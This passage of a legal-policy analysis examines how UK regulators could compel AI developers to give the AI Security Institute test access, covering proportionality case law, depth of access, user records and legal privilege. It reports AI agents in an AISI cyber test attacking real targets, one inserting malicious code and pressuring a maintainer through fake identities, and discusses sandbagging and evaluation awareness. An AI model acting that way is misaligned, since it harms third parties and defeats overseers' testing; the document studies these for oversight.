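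Clause 46 has the same list for national security notices, but the official may omit the reasons if giving them would harm national security. A developer that does not know the reasons for a notice can hardly argue that an item is irrelevant to them. Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow minister, told the committee that the monitoring powers were necessary, but he wanted parliamentary authorities to oversee their use at or near the time, under confidentiality rules. Such oversight would partly make up for missing reasons, as would requiring somebody independent to see the full reasons before the notice is served, though who should approve a notice is a separate decision.

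The bill's list omits some things a developer would want, such as any right of appeal, which a data protection notice must mention. It also suits a single handover of material, whereas testing requires access over a period. A notice for the use of a model should also identify the version, the dates, the number of testers, the help the developer's engineers must give, and the test conditions, such as whether the filters blocking harmful requests stay on. If the notice did not specify the version and conditions, a developer could offer an older model with every filter running and claim to have complied.

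Ordinary information notices may come closer to testing than they first appear, because new regulation 15A lets the regulator require a company to "obtain or generate" information. After an AI agent had disrupted a power company, the regulator could arguably order the developer to rerun the agent in a copy of the same situation and report the results. The developer would reply that "generate" means compiling a table or writing a report, not running an experiment. Even if the regulator won, the developer would run the experiment, so the regulator's own testers could not follow up a surprising answer or check that the developer had tried hard enough to reproduce the failure.

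The bill also lets a regulator publish a notice addressed to a category of unregulated people, rather than sending it to each of them. That works for a simple question, such as which companies supply a certain product to water companies. It would be a bad way to demand use of a model, since the dates, version and conditions will differ for every developer.

### The four questions in *Bank Mellat*

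*Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013) is the usual starting point for proportionality in British courts. The Treasury had banned the UK financial sector from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, saying the bank had provided services to companies involved in Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court quashed the ban by a majority. Any Iranian bank might have provided the same services without knowing what its customers were doing, and the Treasury could not justify singling out Bank Mellat.

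Judges usually take the proportionality test from Lord Reed, who dissented on the result. A public body has to satisfy a court on all four of his questions: whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to the aim, whether a less intrusive measure would do without unacceptably compromising the aim, and whether the harm to the people affected outweighs the likely benefit.

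Suppose Parliament has given AISI a power to test whether frontier models could attack essential services. A developer plans to release a model on 14 April. In February, AISI asks to test it, and the developer declines. AISI then serves a notice demanding ten working days' use of the model in March, with its filters off, and the results of the developer's own hacking tests.

AISI should have no difficulty with the aim. The explanatory notes UK Parliament published with the bill report that the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, managed 204 nationally significant incidents in the year before September 2025, up from 89 the year before. Those figures cover cyber attacks of every kind, so they show that the aim is important but not that this model is dangerous. AISI would still want evidence about the model or one like it.

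The rational connection is a little harder to show. Testing produces evidence about the risk in question, but the developer could question the use of that evidence when AISI has no power to stop the release. The measure only has to contribute to the aim, so AISI could answer that it would use the evidence to warn operators which weaknesses to fix before 14 April. AISI would also have to explain why it chose this developer when others have models of similar ability, since that was the Treasury's weak point in *Bank Mellat*. The explanation is easy if the others have let AISI test their models voluntarily, but AISI would struggle to justify its choice if it simply began with the developer least likely to sue.

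Most of the argument would be about less intrusive measures. The developer might offer its own test report, a test with the filters on, or access after release. AISI can say that it needs an independent check, but it should also identify what the report leaves out. Tests with the filters on would not show what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them, and testing after release would come too late to warn anyone. If AISI also demanded a copy of the model's weights, it would have to justify that separately, because it might be able to get all the information it needs by querying the model.

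In the final balance, the developer would count the engineers' time, the cost of running the model and the risk of a leak. Ten working days in March should not delay the April launch. A notice that arrived two days before the launch and forced a postponement would be much harder to defend, and it would harm others besides the developer. Smith gives the example of a flaw that OpenAI's tools found in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. British companies that receive such tools late may also be late to find their own weaknesses.

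A conflict with foreign law would strengthen the developer's case against a notice. Spencer warned that notices covering information abroad could conflict with companies' privacy duties in other countries. According to TheyWorkForYou's record, Narayan confirmed that notices can cover such information and offered to write to Spencer about the government's contacts with its overseas counterparts. In this example, AISI can avoid much of the problem by not asking for customers' conversations.

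Officials do not have to recite the four questions. In *R (Begum) v Denbigh High School* (2006), a case about a pupil's religious dress, the House of Lords held that courts assess whether the result was proportionate, whatever reasoning led to it. In *Belfast City Council v Miss Behavin'* (2007), it added that it would give less weight to a public body's view if that body had never considered the competing interests. Even brief reasons written before a notice is served would therefore help AISI much more in court than a long witness statement written after the developer sues.

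### Rules that limit discretion

Article 8 also requires any interference to be "in accordance with the law", and a proportionate demand can fail this requirement. The interference must have a legal basis, in rules that the public can find and that are precise enough to stop officials from acting arbitrarily. The same idea applies to interference with possessions under Article 1 of Protocol 1.

*Bridges* shows that an interference with privacy can be proportionate without being in accordance with the law. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near police facial recognition cameras twice, once while shopping in Cardiff and once at a protest outside an arms fair. The Court of Appeal saw no error in the lower court's finding that the police had acted proportionately on both occasions. South Wales Police still lost on Article 8 because its policy let officers add people to a watchlist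 if they were "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone, and did not properly limit where officers could use the cameras.

An AI access power could easily have the same two gaps if it doesn't limit which developers officials may choose or which models they may test. A rule covering "any model that an inspector considers to be of concern" resembles the police watchlist. Smith's complaint that the AI agent clause would give government "very broad discretion" is strongest here, although the regulations could narrow that discretion. They might limit testing to models above a published capability level, or to developers whose agent was involved in an incident or who have refused a reasonable request for voluntary access.

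Consistency also matters when several bodies hold the same power. Twelve regulators currently oversee the regulations that the bill amends. If the water regulator thought it reasonably required an agent's complete logs after every minor fault, while the energy regulator asked for a two-page summary, a developer could not predict what it would have to provide after an incident. Shared guidance would help, particularly if it gave examples of demands that go too far.

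Precise rules give testers less flexibility. A list of dangerous capabilities written this year might omit one that appears next year, and a capability threshold can go out of date within months. But the law does not require a fixed list. Rules can give examples and let officials add categories, provided they publish the additions and their reasons.

### Company records in Strasbourg

Two tax cases from the European Court in Strasbourg show how much a company's protection depends on the procedure around a demand.

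In *Bernh Larsen*, the Norwegian inspectors wanted a copy of the whole server because the three companies had mixed their files, and nobody could separate the tax records without looking through the rest. The tax office had announced the audit well in advance, and company representatives were present when the inspectors visited. When the companies complained, the office kept the copy sealed until it had dealt with the complaint. Norwegian law also required the office to delete its copy after the audit. The court found no violation, by five votes to two.

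In *Italgomme Pneumatici v Italy* (2025), by contrast, the court held unanimously that Italy had violated Article 8 because its law gave officials too much discretion and businesses too little protection. Tax officials and financial police had entered the premises of Italian businesses and copied or seized their books, invoices and other records. Italian law let the officers' own superiors authorise the visits without giving reasons, and set no real limits on what the officers could examine. A business could challenge an inspection in the tax courts only if a tax demand followed, which might take years or never happen. Italy changed its law in summer 2025 to require officials to state the reasons for an inspection.

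The Italian officers took business records that tax inspectors everywhere want to see, while the Norwegian officers asked for everything on a machine, so the Italian demands were not obviously broader. The difference was that a Norwegian company could find out what the inspectors were looking for, object before they read the material, and expect them to delete their copy afterwards.

A frontier model resembles the shared server because a developer cannot hand over only the relevant part. Testers allowed to query a model about hacking could also ask it about chemistry or the developer's business. The notice therefore has to limit what the testers do as well as what the developer provides. AISI could log every query and let the developer, or an independent reviewer, check afterwards that the queries fitted the notice's purpose. Developers would like to see the log, but AISI may not want to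 show them because they could train the next model to do well on the same questions. An independent reviewer would suit both sides better.

### How much courts defer on national security

A court will probably examine a minister's judgement about security less closely than this might suggest. In *Shvidler v Foreign Secretary* and *Dalston Projects v Transport Secretary* (2025), which the Supreme Court heard together, two businessmen challenged sanctions that the government had imposed after Russia invaded Ukraine. The government had frozen the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen, because of his links to the oligarch Roman Abramovich and his former seat on the board of a mining company. It had also detained Dalston Projects' yacht in London, although it had not sanctioned the man behind the company.

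The majority rejected both challenges. It decided for itself whether the measures were proportionate, but gave ministers wide latitude to judge what would put pressure on Russia. The government did not have to prove that freezing one man's money would change the Russian government's conduct. The measure only had to be capable of contributing to the combined effect of the sanctions programme.

Lord Leggatt dissented in Shvidler's case. He thought the government had given no convincing explanation of how it would help to freeze the assets of a man with no apparent influence over the Russian government, and that judges should not accept such severe restrictions on a citizen's freedom without such an explanation. His approach puts more weight on the second of the *Bank Mellat* questions, and requires the government to answer it convincingly for the individual as well as the programme.

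An access notice would usually be far milder than a worldwide asset freeze. If a minister served one for a national security purpose and had evidence that the model could attack power stations, a court following the majority would be very unlikely to quash it. The government could probably show a rational connection by arguing that a single test adds to its overall understanding of AI risk, even if that test alone changed nothing.

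Judges defer to ministers most on predictions about threats and foreign governments, because ministers have information and experience that courts lack. They have less reason to defer on whether ten days of testing would do as well as sixty, or whether inspectors need an engineer's private messages. If a regulator were checking an electricity company's suppliers, a court would give some weight to its technical expertise, but not the deference it gives ministers on foreign policy. Courts also decide for themselves whether a power is too vague to be "in accordance with the law".

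An official preparing a notice would do best to write reasons that would satisfy Lord Leggatt. This takes perhaps one more paragraph, explaining what this test of this model should reveal and who will act on the result. A notice with that paragraph should withstand a challenge under either approach, and the developer's lawyers may advise against bringing one.

### Redrafting a fishing demand

Lawyers call a demand "fishing" when an official asks for a mass of material in the hope that something useful will turn up. An AISI notice of that kind might read:

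> You must provide all documents, data and communications relating to the safety of any AI model that you have developed or are developing, and any access to those models that AISI may require from time to time.

The demand identifies no risk, so nobody can judge whether AISI reasonably requires any of the items. "Relating to the safety of any AI model" could cover most of what a frontier developer's staff have written over the years. The developer could never be sure that it had complied, and "from time to time" would leave it open to further requests indefinitely. *Bernh Larsen* would not justify the notice, because the Norwegian inspectors in that case had a stated purpose and made one copy of one server.

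Suppose instead that AISI asked for what it needed in the earlier example:

> 1. AISI needs to assess whether Model M can break into the kind of networks that essential services use, so that it can warn operators before you release the model on 14 April.
> 2. From 8 to 19 March, you must let up to six AISI testers query the version of Model M that you intend to release. The model will run on your servers with its refusal filters off, and you must provide an engineer to deal with faults during working hours.
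> 3. By 5 March, you must give AISI the results of all tests of Model M's hacking ability that you have run since 1 January, with each test's instructions and scoring rules.
> 4. AISI requires this access and these results because your published results cover only tests with the filters on, and because you declined its request of 8 February.
> 5. This notice does not cover training data, source code, customers' conversations or internal messages.
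> 6. If you can meet the purpose in paragraph 1 in a less burdensome way, tell AISI by 26 February.
> 7. If you do not comply, AISI may impose a penalty. The attached sheet explains the penalties and how to appeal.

This version would probably pass the test. Every item serves the purpose in paragraph 1, and under paragraph 6 AISI gets evidence about less intrusive measures before a court asks for it. A developer that doesn't reply will find it harder to argue later that a less intrusive measure was available.

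By excluding internal messages, paragraph 5 may deprive testers of evidence that engineers had seen worrying behaviour and never tested it properly. AISI could recover some of that information by first asking for a list of every safety test the developer had run on Model M, with dates but no results. Providing the list would be a small burden and would help AISI choose what to demand next, but the list would not reveal a problem that the developer had never tested for. If the model also turned out to be good at designing viruses, the testers could not investigate that under a notice about network security. AISI would need another notice and a statutory purpose that covered biological risks.

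## Choosing how deep the access goes: queries, internals, weights and user records

An access notice can require anything from a login for querying a model to a complete copy of its weights. Deeper access lets testers find more, but it also exposes more of the developer's secrets and costs more to secure. The proportionality test covers whether a less intrusive measure would be enough, and that applies to the choice of access level. An official should be able to explain what each level would reveal that a shallower one would not.

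Most outside testers have black-box access, which lets them query a model and read its answers but not look inside it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this was not enough. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible questions, and their assumptions influence which ones. They may also misjudge why a model gave an answer, because they know little about how the developer built it. White-box access, which includes the model's weights and internal activity, helps with these problems.

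*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and lists its advantages: testers observe how the real system behaves, the same method works on any model, and the developer discloses less. The paper does not settle when an audit needs deeper access, which an official defending a notice would have to establish for the particular model.

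### Ordinary queries

With ordinary queries, testers use the model as a customer would, with every safeguard on. This is the right access for checking whether the safeguards work, which Narayan listed in October as part of AISI's testing. Anyone can buy this access once the model is on sale, so a notice is useful mainly before release. A notice can also lift the usual limits on how many queries a customer may send. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that those limits can leave testers with too few results to be statistically reliable.

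The developer's main risk is that someone trains a competing model on the answers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) give the example of DeepSeek in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-funded study for the defence think tank RUSI. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company might have used large-scale automated queries to copy what OpenAI's models could do. A few thousand test questions about hacking would be a poor basis for copying a frontier model, so a developer would struggle to resist a notice on this ground.

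Refusals are the usual reason for seeking access beyond queries. If a model refuses to write an attack, testers cannot tell whether it is unable to write one or was only trained to refuse.

### Queries with the safeguards off

Some safeguards are separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers, while others come from training the model to refuse. Testers can ask the developer to switch off the filters, or to supply a version of the model without the refusal training. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI has the filters switched off in cyber tests to measure the most a model can do. A court would probably accept that reason without much evidence about the particular model, because the filters hide what AISI wants to measure.

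The report mainly covers what went wrong in one of those tests in July 2026. AISI set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with the open internet available, and ran it 122 times. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the challenge and targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic and found no evidence of real-world harm.

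Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three similar incidents involving another outside tester. A mistake in the tester's environment gave Claude models internet access, and the models, which were also running without cyber safeguards, got into real computer systems.

Developers can therefore argue that unfiltered testing endangers third parties, though this supports putting conditions on the testers more strongly than it supports refusing them access. AISI (2026) has since accepted that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. A notice for unfiltered access should commit the testers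 to using such monitoring and restricting internet access. The restriction would make tests somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker can use the whole internet, but testers could still let the model download approved tools.

The July incident also shows the value of reading a model's reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Testers who had only interviewed the model would have been reassured. Customers often see only a summary of the reasoning, so a notice should specify the full text.

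AISI reads test transcripts by hand to check that cheating has not inflated a model's results. Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch, because the transcript can look like a genuine failure. Testers have grounds for deeper access if a model does much worse than its predecessor or than the developer's own tests suggest, or if its reasoning mentions that it may be in a test.

### Fine-tuning

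Fine-tuning means training a model a little more on examples that the testers choose. It can bring out an ability that the model has but does not show. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much this helps testers deal with sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which would underperform on some tests, and a second team had to work out which two.

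In the first phase, the second team had 160 working hours and could query the models and examine their internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one that was underperforming and wrongly flagging all three that were not. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models. It then found the underperforming model it had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly.

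Training on a single correct answer restored both underperforming models to full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been concealing an ability. This uncertainty matters less for an access notice than for the experiment, because AISI needs to know what a model can do and can find that out without deciding whether the model concealed it.

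The experiment may make fine-tuning look better than it is. The researchers had deliberately trained the two models to underperform, and concealment that arose in some other way might be harder to remove. The second team had also spent 160 hours on the same models before it could train them.

Fine-tuning produces an altered copy of the model, which may be more dangerous than the one the developer plans to sell. Charnock and colleagues warn that the training examples could also help criminals if leaked. The developer can reduce both risks by running the training itself, on examples the testers send, and deleting the altered copy afterwards. A notice could also limit the number of examples; the second team in the experiment could use no more than sixteen.

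A power to "test" a model may not extend to changing it, so legislation meant to allow fine-tuning should expressly give testers the power to require a modified copy.

### Internal activity

As a model processes text, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple detector, called a probe, to find a pattern in these numbers, such as a sign that the model has recognised that it is being tested.

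*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) compared probes with the models' own answers on 11 open-weight models. The probes generally did better. For one small Llama model, the probe scored 0.873, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the model's own answers were right 50.8% of the time. This comparison is rough because the scores measure different things and the model often failed to give a usable answer. The probes' advantage also varied considerably between models, and one small Gemma model's own answers were right 77% of the time.

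Those models are much less capable than frontier ones, and probes can mislead. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, probes correctly flagged one underperforming model but also wrongly flagged honest ones. A probe can give testers a reason to distrust a reassuring result, but they should look for other evidence before accusing a developer. The best reason to ask for internal access is therefore a sign that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

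Developers worry that testers could learn how they built the model. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal its size and parts of its design. But testers rarely need to take this data away, because they can run their probes on the developer's machines and take only the scores.

### Deciding when to go deeper

Testers can start with deeper access without first trying each shallower kind. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the depth of access to the model. Queries might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capability would call for fine-tuning and some access to internals, and a still larger jump would call for full white-box access. A court might well accept a jump in capability as a reason to start with deeper access if AISI had evidence of it.

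Time before a release is also often short. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If testers had to finish their queries, write up the results and serve a second notice before they could fine-tune the model, they would probably run out of time before the release.

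A single notice can avoid this by making the deeper access conditional. For example, it could require the developer to let AISI fine-tune a copy of the model within two working days if the model scores less than half what its predecessor did on a named hacking test. The developer would know in advance what it might have to provide, and AISI would get the deeper access only if the first results justified it.

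### A copy of the weights or a test on the developer's machines

Testers with a copy of the weights could run any test for as long as they liked without the developer watching, but nobody can reverse a leak. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model in 2023, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

A developer can reply that testers don't need their own copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues write that white-box tests can run through an interface to the developer's servers, or at its offices, so that the weights stay with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes two further precautions, clean rooms (isolated environments for analysing sensitive material) and clean teams (whose members see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions). If a developer offered AISI fine-tuning and probes on those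 terms, a copy of the weights would add little to what AISI could discover, so a notice that still demanded one would probably be disproportionate.

Testers' first answer is that their independence could suffer, because a developer that controls the machines may be able to see their questions, change the model between tests or restrict what they can run.

Even an honest developer can miss incidents in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a July search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where Claude had reached real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group.

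Somebody else must also be able to repeat the test. Developers replace their models every few months, and a result that nobody can reproduce is weak evidence in a dispute. In October, AISI published its simulated reruns of the July incident. It could not have run them if it had lost access to Mythos 5 in August.

A notice can deal with most of this without requiring a transfer of the weights. It can require the developer to keep the tested version available for a year and to let testers work without its staff monitoring their questions. It can also require a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Matching codes from March and June, for example, would show that the file was the same on both dates.

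The fingerprint doesn't prove that the machine is running that file, or that customers will get the same model. Special hardware might eventually prove this, and Narayan said in October that the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help verify developers' claims. Charnock and colleagues think existing secure computing tools still need to become more efficient at this scale. For now, testers would have to inspect the set-up themselves and rely on the penalties for deceiving them.

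AISI would have its strongest case for a copy of a model's weights if the developer had already interfered with a test on its own machines, or was about to delete the model after a serious incident. AISI would also have to show that it could keep the copy safe. Developers would cite the July incident against it, although the agents in that test used internet access that AISI had given them and did not try to break out of its test environment. AISI would not need to compel a copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights.

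### Records of users' conversations

A demand for users' conversations affects people who never receive the notice and so have little chance to challenge it. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 8 protected an employee's private messages on an account he had set up for work. Article 8 would very probably protect conversations with a chatbot too.

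Most tests don't need user records, because testers can find out what a model can do by writing their own questions. Inspectors need the records to find out what has already happened, such as how an agent came to shut down a hospital's network or whether criminals are getting past a model's filters. After an incident at one hospital, they could usually limit the demand to that agent's sessions there. Finding near misses would require a much wider search. Narayan said in October that the government was considering how to identify and report near misses.

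UK data protection law applies to both the developer and the testers. The developer needs a lawful basis for disclosing personal data, and a valid notice provides one by creating a legal obligation to disclose. A voluntary request creates no such obligation, so a notice can make sharing easier even for a willing developer. AISI would need its own lawful basis, normally that it needs the data for a public task laid down in law. Both would have to meet an extra condition for details about health, religion or sexuality, which any large set of conversations will contain.

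They must also limit the data to what the purpose requires. Before receiving conversations in bulk, AISI would almost certainly have to write an impact assessment setting out the risks to users and how it would reduce them. If it considers alternatives properly in that assessment, it can also use it to show a court why a less intrusive demand would not have been enough.

Foreign law may still prevent a developer from disclosing user records. The EU's data protection rules do not treat a British notice as a legal obligation that justifies disclosure, so a developer would need another basis for handing over European users' data. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what some online services can give foreign governments. A US-UK agreement relaxes that restriction for serious crime, but not for safety testing. How far the Act applies to chatbots is unsettled. Limiting a notice to UK users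 would avoid most of the European problem but not the American one.

There are several ways to ask for less than the full records.

| What the developer provides | What testers keep | What testers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Totals, such as how many requests the filters blocked | The scale of a known problem | A check on how the developer classified each request |
| Conversations that match a search | Real examples of a known kind of misuse | Misuse that the search does not catch |
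| A random sample with names removed | A fair picture of common behaviour | Most rare events, and some context |
| Invented conversations modelled on real ones | Realistic material for testing the model | Evidence of what users did |

Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of usernames, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. Testers should therefore treat a redacted conversation as personal data unless they can show that nobody could reasonably work out who wrote it.

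A US court has already ordered disclosure on a similar scale. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. OpenAI had wanted to search them and disclose only the relevant ones. A more senior judge upheld the order in January 2026, rejecting the argument that the court had to choose the least burdensome option. A British court reviewing an access notice would give OpenAI's alternative more weight, because it would have to consider whether a less intrusive measure was good enough.

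Random samples work well for common behaviour, but they must be large to catch rare events. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a certain kind of misuse, testers need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. If the rate is one in 100,000, they need about 300,000.

Invented conversations avoid the privacy problem if they contain nothing taken from real users. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated deployment that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Invented conversations are therefore a good substitute for real ones when AISI wants to see how a model behaves, but they cannot show how often customers misuse it.

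For rare events, a search on the developer's own machines is usually better. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The transcripts were mostly records of tests and training, but a developer could search customers' conversations in the same way and give AISI only the relevant ones.

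AISI would need a way to check such a search, given what Anthropic's first one missed. If AISI read a random sample of 3,000 rejected records and found no misuse, it could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of all the rejected records contained misuse. In a search the size of Anthropic's, that would still leave room for about 470,000 missed transcripts. AISI could learn more by having the developer mix invented examples of the misuse into the records before the search, then counting how many the search found.

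## Legal professional privilege: what a developer may withhold

Any search of a developer's records will find emails with its lawyers about whether a release would break the law, whether the company must report an incident, and how to answer the notice itself. The developer can withhold those communications, even if they would help the testers a great deal and the notice is otherwise proportionate. It cannot withhold the model, the logs or most test results. Disputes tend to concern documents that don't clearly belong to either group, such as a test report that a lawyer commissioned.

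### The two branches of the privilege

Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to give or get legal advice, even if no one expects a court case. Litigation privilege also covers confidential communications with third parties, such as a witness or a forensic expert. But it applies only when adversarial proceedings are under way or reasonably expected, and only to communications made mainly for those proceedings. Proceedings to fine the developer would be adversarial, but testing a model to find out what it can do is not.

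The adviser has to be a lawyer. In *R (Prudential plc) v Special Commissioner of Income Tax* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered tax advice that accountants had given to the insurer Prudential. Everyone agreed that the same advice from a solicitor would have been privileged, but the court refused by five votes to two to extend the privilege to accountants, mainly because it thought Parliament should make that choice. A safety consultant's advice to a developer on what the law requires is likewise not privileged. Parliament has, however, given patent attorneys' clients a similar protection.

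Privilege can cover a lawyer's advice on how to present evidence as well as advice on what the law is. In *Three Rivers (No 6)* (2004), the Bank of England's lawyers had advised it on how to present its evidence to an inquiry into its supervision of a failed bank, BCCI, and the House of Lords held that this advice was privileged. Lord Scott said that a judge in doubt should first ask whether the advice relates to the client's legal rights, liabilities, obligations or remedies. If it does, the judge should then ask whether its occasion and purpose make it reasonable to expect privilege. The Court of Appeal set out this test in its earlier judgment in the same case, *R (Prudential plc) v Special Commissioner of Income Tax* (2010). A lawyer's advice on how to explain a bad test result to AISI would probably pass, but the same lawyer's view on whether a spring launch would sell better than an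 autumn one would not.

Once the privilege applies, the courts do not weigh it against the public interest in disclosure. In *R v Derby Magistrates' Court, ex parte B* (1996), a man charged with murdering a girl wanted to see what his stepson had first told his solicitors about the killing. The stepson had confessed to the murder, then blamed the stepfather, and a jury had acquitted him. The House of Lords refused disclosure, although the papers might have helped the defence. Lord Taylor said that if the law had ever needed a balancing exercise, it was "performed once and for all in the 16th century". AISI therefore could not obtain a developer's legal advice by showing that the model was exceptionally dangerous.

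The privilege belongs to the client, who can waive it. So a developer could show testers its lawyers' advice even if the lawyers objected.

### *Morgan Grenfell* and powers written in general words

In the 1990s the bank Morgan Grenfell sold a tax avoidance scheme and told the Inland Revenue how it worked. An inspector also wanted the advice the bank had received from its barrister and solicitors about whether the scheme would succeed, so he served a notice under a power to demand any documents he reasonably thought relevant to a person's tax. Two courts upheld the notice because the wording of the power contained no exception for legal advice.

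The House of Lords reversed the lower courts in *R (Morgan Grenfell & Company Ltd) v Special Commissioner of Income Tax* (2002). Applying the principle of legality, it held that a power to demand documents does not cover privileged ones unless the statute provides for that expressly or by necessary implication.

The Revenue's best argument was that Parliament had considered what protection taxpayers needed and had chosen to give them only the safeguards in the legislation. The legislation required an inspector to get an independent commissioner's consent before serving a notice, for example, and expressly preserved privilege for documents held by lawyers. Lord Hoffmann replied that rules about consent prevent abuse of a power and have nothing to do with privilege. The argument from lawyers' documents also failed. A developer would therefore keep its privilege even if an AI access power required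 a judge to approve every notice, or protected its law firm's files without mentioning the developer's own copies.

Courts occasionally find that a statute overrides privilege by necessary implication. In *McE v Prison Service of Northern Ireland* (2009), the House of Lords held that legislation on covert surveillance allowed the authorities to listen to a detained person's meetings with a lawyer, although the legislation did not mention privilege. A court would find it harder to infer this from a power to compel access to an AI model, because testers can learn what a model does without reading legal advice.

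### *Sports Direct* and the argument for regulators

A regulator might argue that a developer loses little by handing over its legal advice, because the regulator is not the developer's opponent, wants to understand the model, and will keep the advice confidential. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, made a similar argument in *Sports Direct International Plc v The Financial Reporting Council* (2020).

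The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) was investigating the auditors of the retailer Sports Direct, not the retailer itself. In April 2017 it served a notice on Sports Direct for emails about the audit, limited to those held by five named people, within certain dates and matching any of 27 search terms. Sports Direct handed over about 2,000 documents and withheld 40 as privileged. The High Court ordered it to disclose the 40, accepting that giving privileged documents to a regulator in these circumstances did not infringe the privilege.

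The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lady Justice Rose held that there was no such exception for regulators, and the auditing regulations expressly said that a notice did not require privileged material. Legal Futures' *No special rules allowing regulators to override LPP* quotes her finding of "no override of even a technical breach of privilege". The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the court also would not infer an override just because privilege made the FRC's investigation harder.

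The Financial Reporting Council (2020) acknowledged that the ruling protects the audited company as well as the auditor under investigation. This matters when a notice goes to someone other than the developer. If a developer had shared its legal advice in confidence with a hospital while they dealt with an incident, the privilege would still belong to the developer, and the hospital should not hand over the advice without asking the developer first.

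Sports Direct had to give the FRC the ordinary business documents, including contracts, that were attached to some of its privileged emails, but it could withhold the emails themselves. The court held that an ordinary document does not become privileged when someone attaches it to a privileged email. Likewise, a developer that emails its lawyer a spreadsheet of test results must disclose the spreadsheet but can withhold the question it asked about it. The developer would do best to produce the copy from the engineers' own folder, which does not reveal what the lawyer saw.

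### How statutes word the exception

*Morgan Grenfell* protects privilege even when an Act doesn't mention it, and most modern notice powers also include an express exception for privileged material. The wording of these exceptions varies more than one might expect.

| Legislation | What the exception covers | What a drafter should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Act 2008, Schedule 36 (tax) | Anything for which a claim to privilege could succeed in legal proceedings | Protects "any part of a document", so the rest must be produced |
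| Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, section 413 | "Protected items", which the Act defines for itself | Excludes items held to further a criminal purpose |
| Data Protection Act 2018, section 143 | Legal advice about data protection law, and communications for proceedings under it | Does not mention advice on any other law |

Section 413 covers communications between client and lawyer about legal advice, communications with others for legal proceedings, and certain enclosures made for the advice or the proceedings. Like *Sports Direct*, it therefore does not protect a pre-existing spreadsheet. An official can use a statutory definition to know what to look for without reading the case law. But the courts may later develop the privilege in a way that departs from the definition, and lawyers will then argue about which version applies.

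The data protection formula is riskier. Suppose the data protection regulator is investigating a chatbot that revealed customers' details, and the developer has one letter of advice on data protection law and another on whether the chatbot's conduct was a computer crime. Section 143 expressly protects only the first letter, so the regulator could argue that Parliament meant to leave the second unprotected. The Revenue lost a similar argument about partial protection in *Morgan Grenfell*, so the developer would probably win, but it might have to go to court.

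The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill also makes exceptions for privileged material when officials demand information. An exception attached to information notices does not automatically apply to the inspections, tests and interviews that ministers could introduce under the AI agent clause. *Morgan Grenfell* would fill the gap, but an inspector standing in a developer's office should not have to know that. There is little time left to put an exception in the Act, since the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Regulations could still include one. It could follow the tax wording and extend it to inspections:

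> Nothing in these Regulations requires a person to disclose, or to let an inspector see or copy, information or any part of a record for which a claim to legal professional privilege could be maintained in legal proceedings. In Scotland, a claim to legal professional privilege means a claim to confidentiality of communications between a client and a professional legal adviser.

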